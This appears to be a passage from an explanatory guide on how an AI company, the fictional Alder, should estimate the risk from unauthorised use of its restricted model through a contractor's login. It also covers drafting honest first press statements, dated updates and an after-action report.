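If the chance of harm was 50% before the search, a poor search that finds nothing barely lowers it, while a very good one lowers it to about 5%. If nobody has searched yet, d is zero and the chance doesn't change. So if a company truthfully says at noon that it has no evidence of harm, but plans to open the logs at one o'clock, its statement gives no information about whether harm occurred.

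The starting chance of harm matters too. A thorough search that finds nothing is reassuring about people who wanted to try out a new model, but much less so about a known criminal group. Even with d = 0.95, the chance of harm from such a group could still be 31%.

Alder can estimate d roughly. The source says the use lasted 40 days, and Alder has logs for the last 30 of them. If any harm was equally likely on each day, there is a 75% chance that the logs cover it. If the automated checks also detect 80% of attacks in the text they read, d is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A 50% chance of harm then falls to 29% if the checks find nothing.

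A second search helps only if it can find attacks the first one missed. If Alder has people read the same logs, and they also catch 80% of attacks, independently of the automated checks, the two searches catch 96% of the attacks in those logs. But the logs are still missing the first ten days, so d rises only to 0.72 and the chance of harm falls to 22%. Birch's records might cover those days, which could make them more useful than a third reading of the same prompts.

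Alder could test the 80% figure by having colleagues write realistic attack conversations, mixing them into a copy of the logs and counting how many the checks find. The result would probably be too optimistic, because real attackers may disguise their requests better, but it would still be better than a guess.

Alder's press statement should describe the search, including which accounts and dates it covered and whether people or software did the checking, so that readers can judge how much an empty result means. It should leave out these percentages, because the starting chance is a matter of opinion and a figure like 29% would look more precise than it is.

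### Two first statements from the same facts

By 5 p.m., Alder has confirmed the access, disabled the login and finished its first automated check. It doesn't know how many strangers there were, and it is still waiting for Birch's records. A typical company might send the reporter this:

> We are investigating a claim of unauthorised activity in a third-party environment. So far, we have no evidence of harm or of any impact on Alder's core systems.

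Alder could instead send this:

> At 10 a.m. today a reporter told us that people were using our restricted model without permission. Our own monitoring had not alerted us. We confirmed the access from our logs at 11.40 a.m. and disabled the login at 12.10 p.m. It belonged to a contractor that tests the model. We do not yet know how many people used it or when they began. Automated checks of that login's requests since 9 May found no attempts to attack computers. We have no logs from before that date, and we are still checking other logins. We will publish an update by 5 p.m. tomorrow.

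The first statement is accurate, but it leaves out three things Alder knows: whether the claim is true, whether the strangers still have access, and whether anyone has looked at the logs. The second statement mostly describes what Alder did and when, so later findings about the strangers are unlikely to contradict it. The sentence about the automated checks may turn out to be incomplete, but it describes a particular search, and Alder can add to it.

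Lawyers will object to the sentence about monitoring, because somebody suing Alder could quote it. The coalition's framework makes the legal team accountable for external communications, so lawyers at a company that follows it could remove the sentence. They may be right to do so if they expect a lawsuit over that exact point. But the story will make it obvious that a reporter had to tell Alder, so leaving the sentence out would save Alder little embarrassment.

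A more practical objection is that the strangers will read the statement too. They already know the login has stopped working, but they'll also learn that Alder has no logs from before 9 May, which might encourage them to deny whatever they did earlier. Alder could leave out the missing logs for a day or two while it asks Birch for older records, as long as the statement doesn't imply that Alder has checked the entire period.

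The second statement doesn't name Birch, because Alder has only half of the evidence at this point and naming the company might lead others to try its remaining logins. These reasons are much weaker once Alder has closed the route and Birch has had a chance to reply.

If the engineers hadn't found a match by 5 p.m., Alder should have said so. It could still have given the time of the call, confirmed that it had stopped deleting logs, and said that it could neither confirm the claim nor rule it out. A reporter could have printed that, and Alder wouldn't have had to retract it.

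### Updates and the final report

Alder publishes its first update on 9 June, as promised, and then one a week until it has finished the search. It should publish sooner if it finds a victim or discovers that an earlier statement was wrong. Nelson and colleagues recommend procedures that set the times of status updates, but they leave the frequency to the company. They also want public updates on recovery to explain what the company is doing to prevent a recurrence.

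Each update should have its own date and appear on the same page as the earlier ones. Suppose Birch's records show on 15 June that the strangers had also used a second login. Alder should add this under the new date, mark the correction beside the original statement and leave the old wording visible. If Alder silently rewrote the first statement, readers couldn't tell what it had known on 8 June and might wonder what else it had changed.

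Some updates will revive the story, and public relations staff may complain that every one does. But if Alder publishes nothing more, people will keep quoting its incomplete first-day statement for months, as has happened to Anthropic with Mythos.

The coalition recommends an internal review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, focused on weaknesses in the system rather than on blame. Alder should begin the review's timeline on 29 April, when the source says the use started, rather than on the day of the call. Otherwise the review will cover only the response, which took about two hours, and miss the 40 days in which nobody noticed anything.

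Nelson and colleagues also recommend an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons. Alder should publish a version of this report within 45 days of the first statement, rather than keep it internal as a company could. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack after 36 days, and that incident was far more complicated than a shared login.

The published version should give the five dates and the evidence for each, the number of people involved, and what the searches covered. It should state who decided to cut off access and why, and which signs Alder could have noticed earlier. It should also give a completion date for each promised change so that outsiders can check whether it was made on time. If Alder still doesn't understand part of the incident after 45 days, it should publish the rest and list the open questions.

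Such a report could help the next intruder, for example by revealing how many requests a login can send before Alder's monitoring reacts. Alder can leave out such thresholds and the details of how Birch's access worked, and let an outside examiner check the full version.

The source also needs protection at this stage. Alder's staff may not realise that a quoted prompt or the exact time of a session could show the rest of the group who talked to the reporter. Before publishing, Alder should ask the reporter whether any details from the screenshots could identify the source, and remove those that could.
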